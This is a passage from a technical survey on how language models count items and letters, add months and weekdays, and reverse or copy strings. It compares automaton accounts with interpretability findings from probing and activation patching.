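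Dunefsky and colleagues then searched ordinary text for places where these heads produce the same output as they do near the end of a sentence, and found them near the ends of DNA sequences, cryptographic hashes, table cells and tweets in news articles. Many tasks therefore seem to share the countdown. But they picked these examples by hand and did not intervene on them, so the causal evidence comes from the sentences and the random strings.

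Neither mechanism is well described as a chain of discrete states. An automaton could produce the correct line breaks, but for the 28 widths in the test text it would need about 2,300 states, one for each possible count at each width. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead estimates each count from the last line break and the tokens since, without relying on a transition from the previous count. The Llama heads likewise compare the current position with the target at every token, and nothing suggests that they subtract one from a stored number. In both models, neighbouring counts have similar activations. A graded magnitude would also produce the errors seen in each model, which are typically five characters for the Haiku probe and grow slowly in Llama.

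### How far current models can count

Models estimate line lengths well but are bad at exact counting without tools. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count the identical items in strings such as "a, a, a", starting with one item and adding one at a time. A model's counting capacity is the length at which its answers go from mostly right to mostly wrong.

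The median capacity was 50 items. It rose from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the typical context window grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million. Among the newer models, Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352, Claude Fable 5 reached 317, Grok 4.6 reached 226 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning, reached 96. Newer models were not always better. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 counted to 622 and Claude Opus 5 only to 132. Claude Opus 4 had the highest capacity, at 627.

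Counting accuracy stayed near 100% as the number of items grew, then collapsed. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% between 313 and 345 items. In the typical model, the same drop took an increase in items equal to about a tenth of the model's capacity. If models represented the count as a graded magnitude with proportional noise, the drop would take a fivefold increase in items, so this kind of representation can't explain the collapse.

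A bounded counter would explain the sudden drop but fits the other results less well. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs (§) did, although a counter of abstract items would have the same bound for both. Many of the wrong answers were also round numbers, and others differed from the correct count by a constant amount, rather than all being a single final value.

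Past its capacity, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 47 wrong answers, 32 of which were exactly 100 too low, so their last two digits were correct. When Dai and Fan asked only for the last digit, it was right in 233 of 240 cases, on strings of up to 479 items. This pattern is consistent with a model that stores digits separately or represents numbers with periodic features. But Gemini wrote a median of 1,800 tokens of reasoning per question, so it may instead have missed a block of 100 items in its written reasoning. Gemma 4 26B answered immediately, and its most common error was similar, a count exactly ten too low.

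Dai and Fan also found the best evidence that some models carry a count forward. In open models, they replaced the activations of the last eight to twelve items with those from a string with a different number of items, then let the model read more items. A model that updates a running count should continue from the inserted number. The answer matched this prediction exactly in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b, and control edits changed nothing. In a strict automaton, replacing the state after the last item would be enough to change the count. These edits covered several items and most of the layers and still often failed, so the models seem to have a running count but not a clean sequence of states.

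### Correct counts that do not reach the answer

A model can track the right count and still give a wrong answer. In May 2026, two papers reported that models answered incorrectly even though probes could find the right count in their activations.

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" occurs in a list of ten apples. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and two larger Qwen models answered correctly. In Llama-3.2-1B, a linear probe recovered the number of items with an R² above 0.99 at every layer after the embedding. Venkatesh then applied the model's output step to each layer's activations to see which answer they would produce, and traced the 8 to one MLP near the end of the network. Removing that MLP's output changed the model's answer.

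Venkatesh concludes that the MLP overwrites a correct count. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the leading answer just before the MLP was 12, which is also wrong. The probe could also have succeeded by reading the length of the prompt, since each extra apple makes the prompt longer. Dai and Fan avoided this problem in their own models by mixing the target item with others, and they could still read the count separately from the length.

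Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, blames a mismatch between the count and the output head (the unembedding), which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In models from three families, probes again found the count with an R² above 0.99, but the directions that encode it were nearly perpendicular to the rows for the digits, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.032. Retraining only the nine digit rows of Qwen3-8B raised accuracy from 14% to 61% when the model had to choose among nine digits, but the retrained model scored 0% in ordinary text generation. A small trained adjustment to the attention layers raised accuracy in generation from 7% to 83%.

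These numbers are not enough to identify the output head as the cause. Two random directions in Qwen3-8B's 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so near-perpendicular directions are expected by default. Later layers can also change the form of a count before it reaches the output. Garcia's probe read the average activations of the words to be counted, whereas the output head reads only the final position. The success of the attention adjustment suggests that much of the problem was getting the count to that position in a usable form.

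*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., September 2026) tested whether one explanation could cover all models' counting failures by giving seven models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. On lists of familiar words, Qwen 2.5 32B was always right with 10 items but right only 5% of the time with 11, because it tended to answer with a nearby even number. Gemma 2 27B also favoured even numbers. OLMo 2 32B often gave the same few mid-sized numbers, and Llama 3.1 70B usually undercounted.

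When the models were wrong, probes still recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases. Ait Hou and colleagues then tried to correct the models' errors on odd-length lists by reversing the output of a late MLP and halving it. This corrected 20% to 25% of these errors in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, even though Gemma made the same kind of mistake. In Qwen 2.5 32B, it also broke more answers than it fixed.

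| Account | Proposed cause | What interventions did |
|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh | A late MLP writes a fixed wrong number | Removing the MLP's output changed the wrong answer |
| Garcia | The count's direction does not match the digit rows | New digit rows failed in text generation; adjusting attention worked |
| Ait Hou and colleagues | Different models have different late failures | A repair that helped Qwen did little for Gemma |
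| Dai and Fan | The count becomes unreliable, and later layers fail to deliver it | Editing the readable count at the final token did nothing; editing it at every item moved the answer in three of six models |

The studies disagree partly because they used lists of different lengths. The first three used short lists, mostly of 15 items or fewer, where the true count can often be read from inside the model even when its answer is wrong. Dai and Fan used lists beyond each model's capacity, and their probes found only a weakened signal in the early layers and no exact count anywhere. There is strong evidence that the errors have several causes, since the same prompts produce different errors and the same repair has different effects. A successful repair does not prove where the fault was, because changing attention can compensate for a problem elsewhere.

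The most doubtful step in these arguments is inferring from a probe's ability to read the count that the model has the count and fails to use it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) show that this inference can be misleading, using an image model they trained to count shapes. In its last layers, probes could read the total from the shapes' positions with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, probes could barely read the total from those positions, yet swapping the activations changed the answer.

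### What written reasoning changes

Reasoning greatly improves counting when the items are easy to tell apart. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, scattered up to 20 short records through long passages and asked models how many there were. Without reasoning, median accuracy across 12 pairs of models or settings fell from 100% for 3 records to 30% for 10 and 0% for 20, even in passages of only 1,000 tokens. Averaged over all lengths and counts, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points.

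When a model answers directly, the heads that find records spread their attention over most of the records at once. In Qwen3-8B, removing these heads at the answer position changed the count by 55% on average, compared with 4% for random heads in the same layers. The activations at each record contain a rough running count, but neighbouring counts overlap, and a simple classifier identified the correct count only 46% of the time.

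When the model reasons, it lists the records one by one, and before each entry some heads attend mainly to the next record. During this listing, the same kind of classifier identified the running count 98% of the time, but the model had numbered its entries, so the count was already in the text. Shan and colleagues also report interventions that suggest models keep an internal count when they list records without numbers.

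A model can still miss a record when it makes a list, and this becomes more likely as the list gets longer, just as errors become more likely over a longer chain of updates. With 20 records, a 1% chance of missing each record gives 82% accuracy, and a 5% chance gives 36%. This helps explain why reasoning models also get worse in longer passages, where each record is harder to find. With five records, the accuracy of the small Gemma 4 E4B fell from 100% in passages of 1,000 tokens to 43% in passages of 20,000.

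Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, tested more directly whether models keep a running count as they read. Seven models saw one letter per turn and then decided which of two letters had appeared more often. An automaton could solve this by adding 1 for one letter and subtracting 1 for the other, which takes 81 states for a sequence of 40 letters. Each letter would then affect the answer equally, regardless of its position.

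Direct answers did not fit this pattern. The last letters had by far the most influence, and those in the middle had little. On average, the models did about as well as guessing. When the models reasoned before answering, all positions had nearly equal influence. The models had gone back to the letters and counted them, so the written steps seem to have produced a count that did not exist before. Longer sequences also took more reasoning.

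Reasoning did not typically help models count Dai and Fan's identical items. Across 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, though the typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Their explanation is that a written count helps only if the model can find the item it refers to. In a list of records, "record 8" identifies one place in the text, but in a string of a's nothing distinguishes the eighth from the ninth. Some models wrote a numbered list of a's and stopped at a round number, regardless of the string's actual length.

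A control task supports this explanation. GPT-5.6 Terra could count identical items only to about 115, but when it was given the transition table of a four-state automaton and a series of different words as input, it found the final state 97% of the time on inputs of up to 320 words. Its limit on identical items therefore does not come from a general inability to carry out long sequences of steps.

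### Counting letters

Counting the r's in "strawberry" is also difficult because the model receives tokens instead of letters. The tokenizer might split the word into "straw" and "berry", for example. An automaton that reads letters needs only four states and a trivial table to count from 0 to 3. One that reads tokens needs a table entry with the number of r's in every token in the vocabulary. A model has to learn these facts about spelling from its training text.

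Researchers can separate the spelling problem from counting itself by changing how the tokenizer splits the same letters. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, compared strings of letters that the tokenizer merges into groups of two to four with versions in which delimiters keep the letters apart. The correct count is the same in both, but only the delimited version gives the model one item at a time.

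*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on counting a letter that occurred one, two or three times in a word. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave one fixed answer, usually 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Yet probes found information about the letter counts in early and middle layers, and activation patching showed that late MLPs made the correct answer less likely, so tokenization is only part of the problem even in letter counting.

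Tokenization hardly seems to matter when models count whole words in a list. All ten apples in Venkatesh's lists were single tokens, and the models still miscounted them. Ait Hou and colleagues found that every model counted random strings better than common words, although each string took about four times as many tokens. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, which may have helped.

Spelling a word out gives the model separate letters to count. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites earlier studies in which explicit reasoning, rather than larger models or further training, reliably fixed letter counting. By November 2025, leading models could correctly answer how many r's are in "strawberry", but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives examples of small changes that still caused errors, such as adding an extra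 r to the word. These few examples, from models that are now a year old, suggest that the models had learned the answer for "strawberry" without having a reliable way to count letters in other words.

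## Date arithmetic

Working out which month comes twenty months after October is also a counting problem, but the count starts again after every December, so twelve states are enough however large the offset is.

### A twelve-state machine for months

The months are numbered from January = 1 to December = 12, which is the same as 0 modulo 12. The machine reads the offset one digit at a time and keeps only the remainder of the number read so far after division by 12. Writing another digit after a number multiplies the number by 10 and adds the digit, so digit d takes the machine from state s to state (10s + d) mod 12. The machine then reads the name of the starting month and adds that month's number modulo 12.

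| Input | Calculation | New state |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 |
| 2 | 10 × 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 10 × 2 + 0 = 20 | 8 |
| October | 8 + 10 = 18 | 6 (June) |

The machine is in state 8 after reading 8, 20 or 32, and any given continuation leads to the same answer for all three. Any two offsets with different remainders mod 12 need different states, because appending "months after October" gives them different answers. The same construction works for weekdays with seven states and the rule (10s + d) mod 7.

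A model could get the same answers by ordinary addition. It would treat October as 10, add 20 to get 30, and then work out that the thirtieth month is a June. Similarly, a parity model can count all the 1s before checking whether the total is even.

Two questions with the same answer can distinguish the methods. Six months after March and nine months after December are both September, so the twelve-state machine ends in the same state for both. A model that adds first gets 9 for the first question and 21 for the second before converting the sum to a month. Correct answers alone cannot show which method a model uses, because with offsets of up to 24 months there are only 288 possible questions, and even a lookup table could answer them all.

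### Addition as rotation

A third method places the months around a circle, 30 degrees apart. August is at 240 degrees and six months is 180 degrees, so the sum is 420 degrees. That is a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is February. Because positions repeat after a full turn, passing from December to January takes no extra step.

Researchers first found this method in small transformers trained only on modular addition, which means finding the remainder of a + b after division by p. Nanda, Chan and colleagues completely reverse-engineered such networks in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They used a one-layer transformer and p = 113, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023).

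The network stores an angle as a cosine and a sine. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps. For a frequency ω = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number, the network first represents a by cos ωa and sin ωa, and b likewise. It then combines them using the identities

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb,

sin ω(a + b) = sin ωa cos ωb + cos ωa sin ωb.

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos ω(a + b − c). The score is largest when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of p.

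With a single frequency, the wrong answers next to the right one score almost as high (0.998 of the maximum for p = 113 and k = 1). The network therefore adds the scores from several frequencies, so that an answer has to score high on all of them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that these transformers use three to eight frequencies.

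The p points on the circle correspond to the states of an automaton, and adding b is a rotation, which is an element of its transition monoid. The network applies the whole rotation at once, without passing through the states in between.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later named this algorithm the "clock" and found that some networks use another, which they called the "pizza". Adding two points on a circle as vectors gives a vector along the line halfway between them, at the angle ω(a + b)/2. The network then has to double this angle. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) cites later work which found that the MLP does this by a form of numerical integration. Training settings can determine which algorithm a network learns. Both algorithms give the same answers, so the same automaton describes their outputs.

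Researchers can also miss a circle by looking in the wrong coordinates. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime add exponents on a circle. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. The networks had seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm, but only a few frequencies remained when the numbers were arranged by exponent.

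### Circles of weekdays and months

Language models trained on ordinary text also arrange weekdays and months in circles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found these circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping similar features of sparse autoencoders. The paper also tested models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 and 10, so the circles alone are not enough to do the arithmetic.

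Neither of the two larger models could solve the same problems in mathematical notation, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7). One might expect a model with a general method for adding on circles to solve both versions.

To test whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues replaced the point for the starting day with the point for another day and set the other activations at that token to their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all the activations at that token. So the models get the starting day from the circle, but this doesn't show that they add by rotating around it. A model that converts the circle's point for Thursday to 4 and then adds ordinary numbers would respond to the intervention in the same way.

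Engels and colleagues also found that the point for a day moved slightly towards the previous day when "very early on" came before the day's name, and towards the next day when "very late on" did. This suggested that the circle is continuous, with the hours of the day between the weekdays. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and found something closer to seven separate states. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed, later layers and the output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between.

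Clock times shifted the points by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Gupta and colleagues then used prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday halfway to the next one changed the predicted hour by about a minute, whereas an equally large move outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", didn't produce points between the two days either. The activations stayed close to one of the days but moved towards the centre.

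Gupta and colleagues caution that part of the pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, and that researchers do not yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies the activations a model normally uses. Still, their results fit a representation with seven states better than one with a continuous angle. The results concern how the model stores a weekday, not how it gets from one weekday to another.

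### Ordinary numbers have periods too

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models also use circles for ordinary numbers, with periods that suit the decimal system. They modelled a number a as a combination of a itself and the pairs

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

These pairs are called Fourier features. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 8, 18 and 28 fall on the same point, so a number's position on this circle gives its last digit. The circle with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a helix because the linear part keeps growing while the circular parts repeat.

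On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. In some layers, patching in a fitted helix for the sum restored the right answer better than patching in the top 27 principal components.

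They call this the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, so it is a hypothesis that this step uses trigonometric identities.

None of these periods is 7 or 12. A model that adds months by rotation needs a circle with a period of 12 at the point where it does the addition.

### Llama adds first and finds the month later

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for such a circle in Llama-3.1-8B and found ordinary addition instead. They asked the model about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles. Within one cycle, the model was right on 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions. The table also sorts the answers by the sum of the offset and the number of the starting month, day or hour.

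| Task | Offset within one cycle | Offset in the second cycle | Sum within one cycle | Larger sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 49% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 51% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 45% | 100% | 61% |

The model was almost perfect until the sum passed the end of the cycle, and much worse afterwards. A model that rotates around a circle should be as accurate on four months after November as on four months after January. The drop is therefore a first sign that the model uses ordinary addition, although questions that cross the end of a year may also be rarer in the training text.

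To find where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a form of activation patching that swaps only a few learned directions. Suppose the base prompt asks for two months after April and the source prompt asks for six months after October. If one could replace only the starting month, the base prompt would become two months after October, and the answer would be December. The method searches for a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix R, for which the swap

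h = h_base + R Rᵀ(h_source − h_base)

produces that answer. Here h_base and h_source are the activations from the two prompts. The swap changes the part of the base activation that lies along the chosen directions and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts R but not the model. For each task, they trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested on 512 others, using only prompts that the model answers correctly.

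Separate searches at every layer covered the starting month, the offset and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, at the last token, swapping the starting point or the offset succeeded 93% to 99% of the time on the three cyclic tasks. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer worked in 85% to 98% of cases. Much of the combining of the two inputs must therefore happen in this MLP. No circle for the answer could be recovered at that point, and one became reliably visible only in layers 22 to 25.

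In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found that a search over directions can produce spurious successes, including on two-digit addition. The strongest evidence in Feucht and colleagues' study therefore comes from swaps between different tasks. They fitted directions separately for the month task and for plain addition, so the directions were never fitted to carry a sum from one task to the other.

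They first copied layer 18 activations from addition problems into the cyclic tasks. If the model represents months as numbers at that layer, activations from "6+8=" should change the answer to any month question to February, the fourteenth month counting from January. Copying produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three tasks. For months, it did so about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention.

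They also swapped activations in the other direction, from month questions into unrelated addition problems. Activations from "six months after August" should make the model answer 14 (8 + 6). Over 60% of these swaps gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The model may never fill in the hundreds digit for months, because the sums are always small. The swaps never made the model answer with a month.

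Month questions with the same answer also gave different numbers when their sums differed. For example, two questions whose answer was September could give 9 and 21. The twelve-state machine would have merged these cases by then, but Llama had not.

The model gets some month questions wrong, such as which month comes 20 months after October. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from these questions into addition problems, the model output the correct sum (30 in the October example) in 63% of interventions. So the model had often added correctly and then failed to find the right month, which its answers alone would not show.

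### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that do the adding. They measured how much of each layer-18 MLP neuron's output falls along the directions that carry the sum in plain addition. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP, passed their threshold. These 28 included nearly all the neurons that passed it for months, weekdays or hours. The next table shows accuracy when only these 28 neurons are active in the layer-18 MLP, and when only they are switched off. For the cyclic tasks, it covers offsets within one cycle.

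| Task | Normal | Only the 28 neurons active | The 28 neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 86% | 24% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% |

The neurons form groups whose activity repeats as the sum grows, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, the sum for four hours after 18:00 is 22, so the period-2 group signals an even number, the period-5 group a remainder of 2, and so on. Two neurons handle parity, and switching off just these two moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

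The periods 2, 5 and 10 together determine only a number's last digit. That would not be enough to identify the month, since 14 and 24 have the same last digit but stand for February and December. The model needs the longer periods, or some other record of the number's size, to tell them apart.

Feucht and colleagues could also steer the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours towards a chosen sum, using Fourier features fitted only on addition. This supports the idea of a shared adder, but the test was rough. They had to enlarge the features tenfold, and steering mostly failed on some prompts, such as three months after January.

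The results are messiest for weekdays. Sums patched out of weekday questions were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the days, but switching off the 28 neurons clearly damages its weekday answers.

They also did not study how the model turns 14 into February. That second stage might be little more than a table of familiar cases, or a set of heuristics like those other researchers have found in arithmetic. Either would fit the model's accuracy on month questions. It was right on every question with a sum of up to 12, 68% with sums from 12 to 24, and 31% with larger sums.

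The twelve-state machine therefore describes Llama's answers well for small sums, and Llama represents the months in a circle both where the question names the starting month and, in late layers, where the answer forms. But the machine does not describe the addition in between. A machine with a separate state for each sum up to 36 would come closer, because Llama adds first and only then treats 9 and 21 as the same month. The study covers one model and only questions that count forwards, so other models may work differently, and so may Llama when asked which month is four months before July.

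### Month lengths and leap years

Arithmetic on full dates is harder than on months or weekdays alone, because months have between 28 and 31 days and years have 365 or 366. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. Every 400 years therefore contain 97 leap years and 400 × 365 + 97 = 146,097 days. This is exactly 20,871 weeks, so the calendar, including the weekdays, repeats every 400 years.

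A machine that moves forward one day at a time and outputs the day and month needs 146,097 states, because the pattern of leap years repeats only after that many days and any two positions in the cycle eventually lead to different dates.

Finding the weekday of a written date takes far fewer states. Once the machine reads the year, it only has to store which weekday the year starts on and whether it is a leap year, a total of 14 combinations. After it reads the month, seven states are enough if the date is valid.

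There is also a short formula, which Christian Zeller published in the 1880s. For day d of month m in year y, the weekday is

(d + ⌊13(m + 1)/5⌋ + y + ⌊y/4⌋ − ⌊y/100⌋ + ⌊y/400⌋) mod 7,

where the brackets mean rounding down and 0 stands for Saturday. January and February count as months 13 and 14 of the previous year. For 14 March 2025, the sum is 14 + 10 + 2025 + 506 − 20 + 5 = 2540. Its remainder is 6, so the day was a Friday.

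Zeller's formula adds ordinary numbers and reduces the total at the end, as Llama does with months. A lookup table with 146,097 entries and a machine that reads the date digit by digit give the same answers as the formula. A model may also have memorized the weekdays of recent dates, since text often gives the date and weekday together.

Adding months to a full date can also produce a date that doesn't exist, such as 31 February for 31 January plus one month. Software commonly uses the last day of February instead. Starting from 31 January 2025, adding one month twice then gives 28 March, while adding two months at once gives 31 March. The month machine can add offsets together before applying them, but doing this with full dates can change the answer.

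### How tokenizers split dates

The month machine reads one digit at a time, but a language model receives the pieces its tokenizer produces. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) compares how tokenizers split 10271606, which stands for 27 October 1606.

| Tokenizer | Pieces |
|---|---|
| Split by meaning | 10, 27, 1606 |
| OLMo | 10, 27, 16, 06 |
| GPT-3 | 1027, 16, 06 |
| Llama 3, GPT-4o | 102, 716, 06 |
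| Gemma, Qwen | eight single digits |

In Llama 3 and GPT-4o, the token 716 contains the last digit of the day and the first two digits of the year. Such a model has to work out which digits belong together before it can use the date.

Bhatia and colleagues scored each tokenizer by how far its splits of dates depart from a split by meaning. Across six models and four historical periods, accuracy on questions about dates tended to fall as this score rose (correlation −0.61). GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, for example, was 70.5% on dates from 2010 to 2025, 61.7% on dates before 2000 and 58.2% on dates after 2025. But recent dates are also the most common in training text, so familiarity may explain some of the difference.

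Single digits also score worse than Llama 3's three-digit pieces. But they are better for a machine that works digit by digit, because it could use them directly, whereas it would need special rules for 716. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that single digits can make calculation easier.

Date arithmetic was difficult for all the models tested. The questions included "What date is 10,000 days before 5/4/2025?", which has two correct answers: 17 December 1997 if the date means 4 May, and 18 November 1997 if it means 5 April. OLMo-2-7B got 65% right, GPT-4o-mini 57% and Llama-3.1-8B 35%. But every model scored at least 88% when asked whether two differently written dates were the same.

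To find where models combine the pieces of a date, Bhatia and colleagues trained probes on this second task. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe first reached 80% accuracy at layer 4 for dates before 2010, but only at layer 17 for dates from 2010 to 2025. In the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, a probe reached 80% at layer 12 for the older dates and never reached it for the recent ones. Larger models thus seem to assemble older dates in earlier layers, though the late layer for recent dates in Qwen2.5-7B complicates this pattern.

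A larger study found that splitting matters much more in some languages than in others. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 20 models on 15,000 questions in five languages, without letting them write out intermediate steps. The correlation between splitting and accuracy on date arithmetic was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic but only −0.17 in English. In English and Chinese, a better predictor of accuracy was how well a linear probe could read years, months and days from the model's activations.

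Models may have seen enough split-up English dates to learn how the pieces fit together. However, Hausa and Arabic were the only languages in the study with little training text, and tokenizers tend to split rare text. The shortage of training text may therefore explain both the poor splitting and the models' poor knowledge of these languages. The study also tested models such as GPT-4o answering directly, so its results are a poor guide to what current models can do when they write out the steps or run code.

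The Japanese calendar numbers years from the start of each emperor's era, so 2026 is Reiwa 8. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) found that frontier models and models trained mainly on Japanese could do basic conversions, but most models struggled with harder tasks, including arithmetic, and gave inconsistent answers. Conversion thus seems to be the easier part with Japanese years, whereas with months Llama often got the sum right but failed at the conversion.

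## Reversal and copying

Counting and date arithmetic need only a summary of the input. To reverse a string, a machine needs all of it.

Suppose a one-way transducer that reverses strings has read ten letters. It cannot have written anything yet, because the next letter might be the last and would then have to come first in the output. If the string ends after ten letters, the machine must write all ten in reverse using only its state, so each ten-letter string must leave it in a different state. With a 26-letter alphabet, that takes 26^10 states, or about 1.4 × 10^14. Each further letter multiplies the number by 26, so no finite number of states is enough for strings of every length. According to *Reversible Pebble Transducers* (2025), a one-way transducer cannot reverse strings even if it is allowed to guess what comes later in the input.

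Copying is much easier than reversal for a one-way transducer that can write each letter as soon as it reads it, because it needs only one state. But a language model usually receives the whole string before it starts to answer, and a one-way machine that had to read the whole string first would need as many states for copying as for reversal.

### Machines that can go back over the input

A two-way transducer can move its reading head left as well as right. At each step, the state and the symbol under the head determine the next state, what the machine writes and which way the head moves. Marks at both ends of the input show where to turn round. *Register transducers are marble transducers* (Douéneau-Tabot, Filiot and Gastin, 2020) describes how such a machine reverses a string. The machine moves its head to the right end without writing anything, then moves it left and writes each letter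 it passes. The paper's definition requires the head to finish at the right end, so the machine needs a third state to move it back there.

| State | At a letter | At the left mark | At the right mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the end (start) | move right | move right | switch to Write, move left |
| Write | write the letter, move left | switch to Finish, move right | does not occur |
| Finish | move right | does not occur | stop |

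This works for strings of any length. The machine keeps its place in the input through the position of its head, not its state. On a ten-letter string, the head has 12 possible positions, counting the two marks, so there are only 36 combinations of state and position.

Douéneau-Tabot and colleagues also describe a machine that reverses a string in one pass with a single state. It has a register, which can hold a string of any length, and it puts each new letter in front of the ones already there. The ten letters have to be somewhere, whether in the states, in a register or on the tape. So whether reversal counts as a finite-state task depends on what access a machine has to its input. (For yes-or-no questions this makes no difference, since two-way automata recognize exactly the regular languages.)

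Like the one-way machine, a recurrent network with a fixed amount of memory has to store about 4.7 bits per letter, so its memory limits the length of the strings it can reverse. A transformer keeps the activations at every earlier position, and attention can read any of them without passing over the ones in between. *Transformers as Transducers* (Strobl, Angluin and colleagues, 2024) proves that idealized transformers can compute a large class of the functions that two-way transducers compute, including reversal.

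### Induction and anti-induction heads

A transformer can copy a string with two attention heads in different layers. The first is a previous-token head. It attends from each position to the one before and adds a record of that token to the residual stream. For the string PLANT, this gives:

| Token | start | P | L | A | N | T | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the previous token | none | start | P | L | A | N | T |

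The second is an induction head, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. It finds the position whose record matches the latest token and copies the token at that position. If the model has written PLA, the latest token is A. The record at N's position is A, so the head copies N. At the next step, the latest token is N, so the head copies T.

For backward copying, the token and the record swap roles. An anti-induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the latest token and copies its record. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, suggested that such heads should exist by symmetry. The separator's record is T, so the output begins with T. In the input, T has the record N, N has the record A, and so on back to P, whose record is the start marker, which means that the output is complete. (The head has to skip the letter that the model has just written,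 since that letter has a record too.)

This is much like the Write state of the two-way machine, except that the latest letter in the output marks the place in the input. It can do so only if the letter occurs once. Changing the L to an N gives the string PNANT:

| Token | start | P | N | A | N | T | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the previous token | none | start | P | N | A | N | T |

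After the model writes PN, two positions in the input have the record N, those of A and T. The head should choose A, since choosing T would skip two letters. After PNAN, the head has the same two options but should choose T, since choosing A would repeat part of the string. Backward copying has the same problem after TN, because one N has the record A and the other has the record P.

A head that matches the last two letters can distinguish PN from AN, and longer matches resolve more cases. But a string can repeat blocks of any length, and all the contexts within a long run of one letter are the same.

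### Forward is easier than backward, but only after pretraining

Veitsman and colleagues tested copying and reversal, along with the single steps that make them up. In the single-step tasks, a model sees a string and a query letter, and must return the letter to the left or right of the query's only, first or last occurrence. They predicted which tasks transformers can carry over to longer inputs by working out which ones have a program in C-RASP with positional information.

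| Task | Program to the right or forwards? | Program to the left or backwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Find the neighbour of a letter that occurs once | yes | yes |
| Find the neighbour of a letter's first occurrence | yes | yes |
| Find the neighbour of a letter's last occurrence | no | no |
| Copy a string without repeats | yes | yes |
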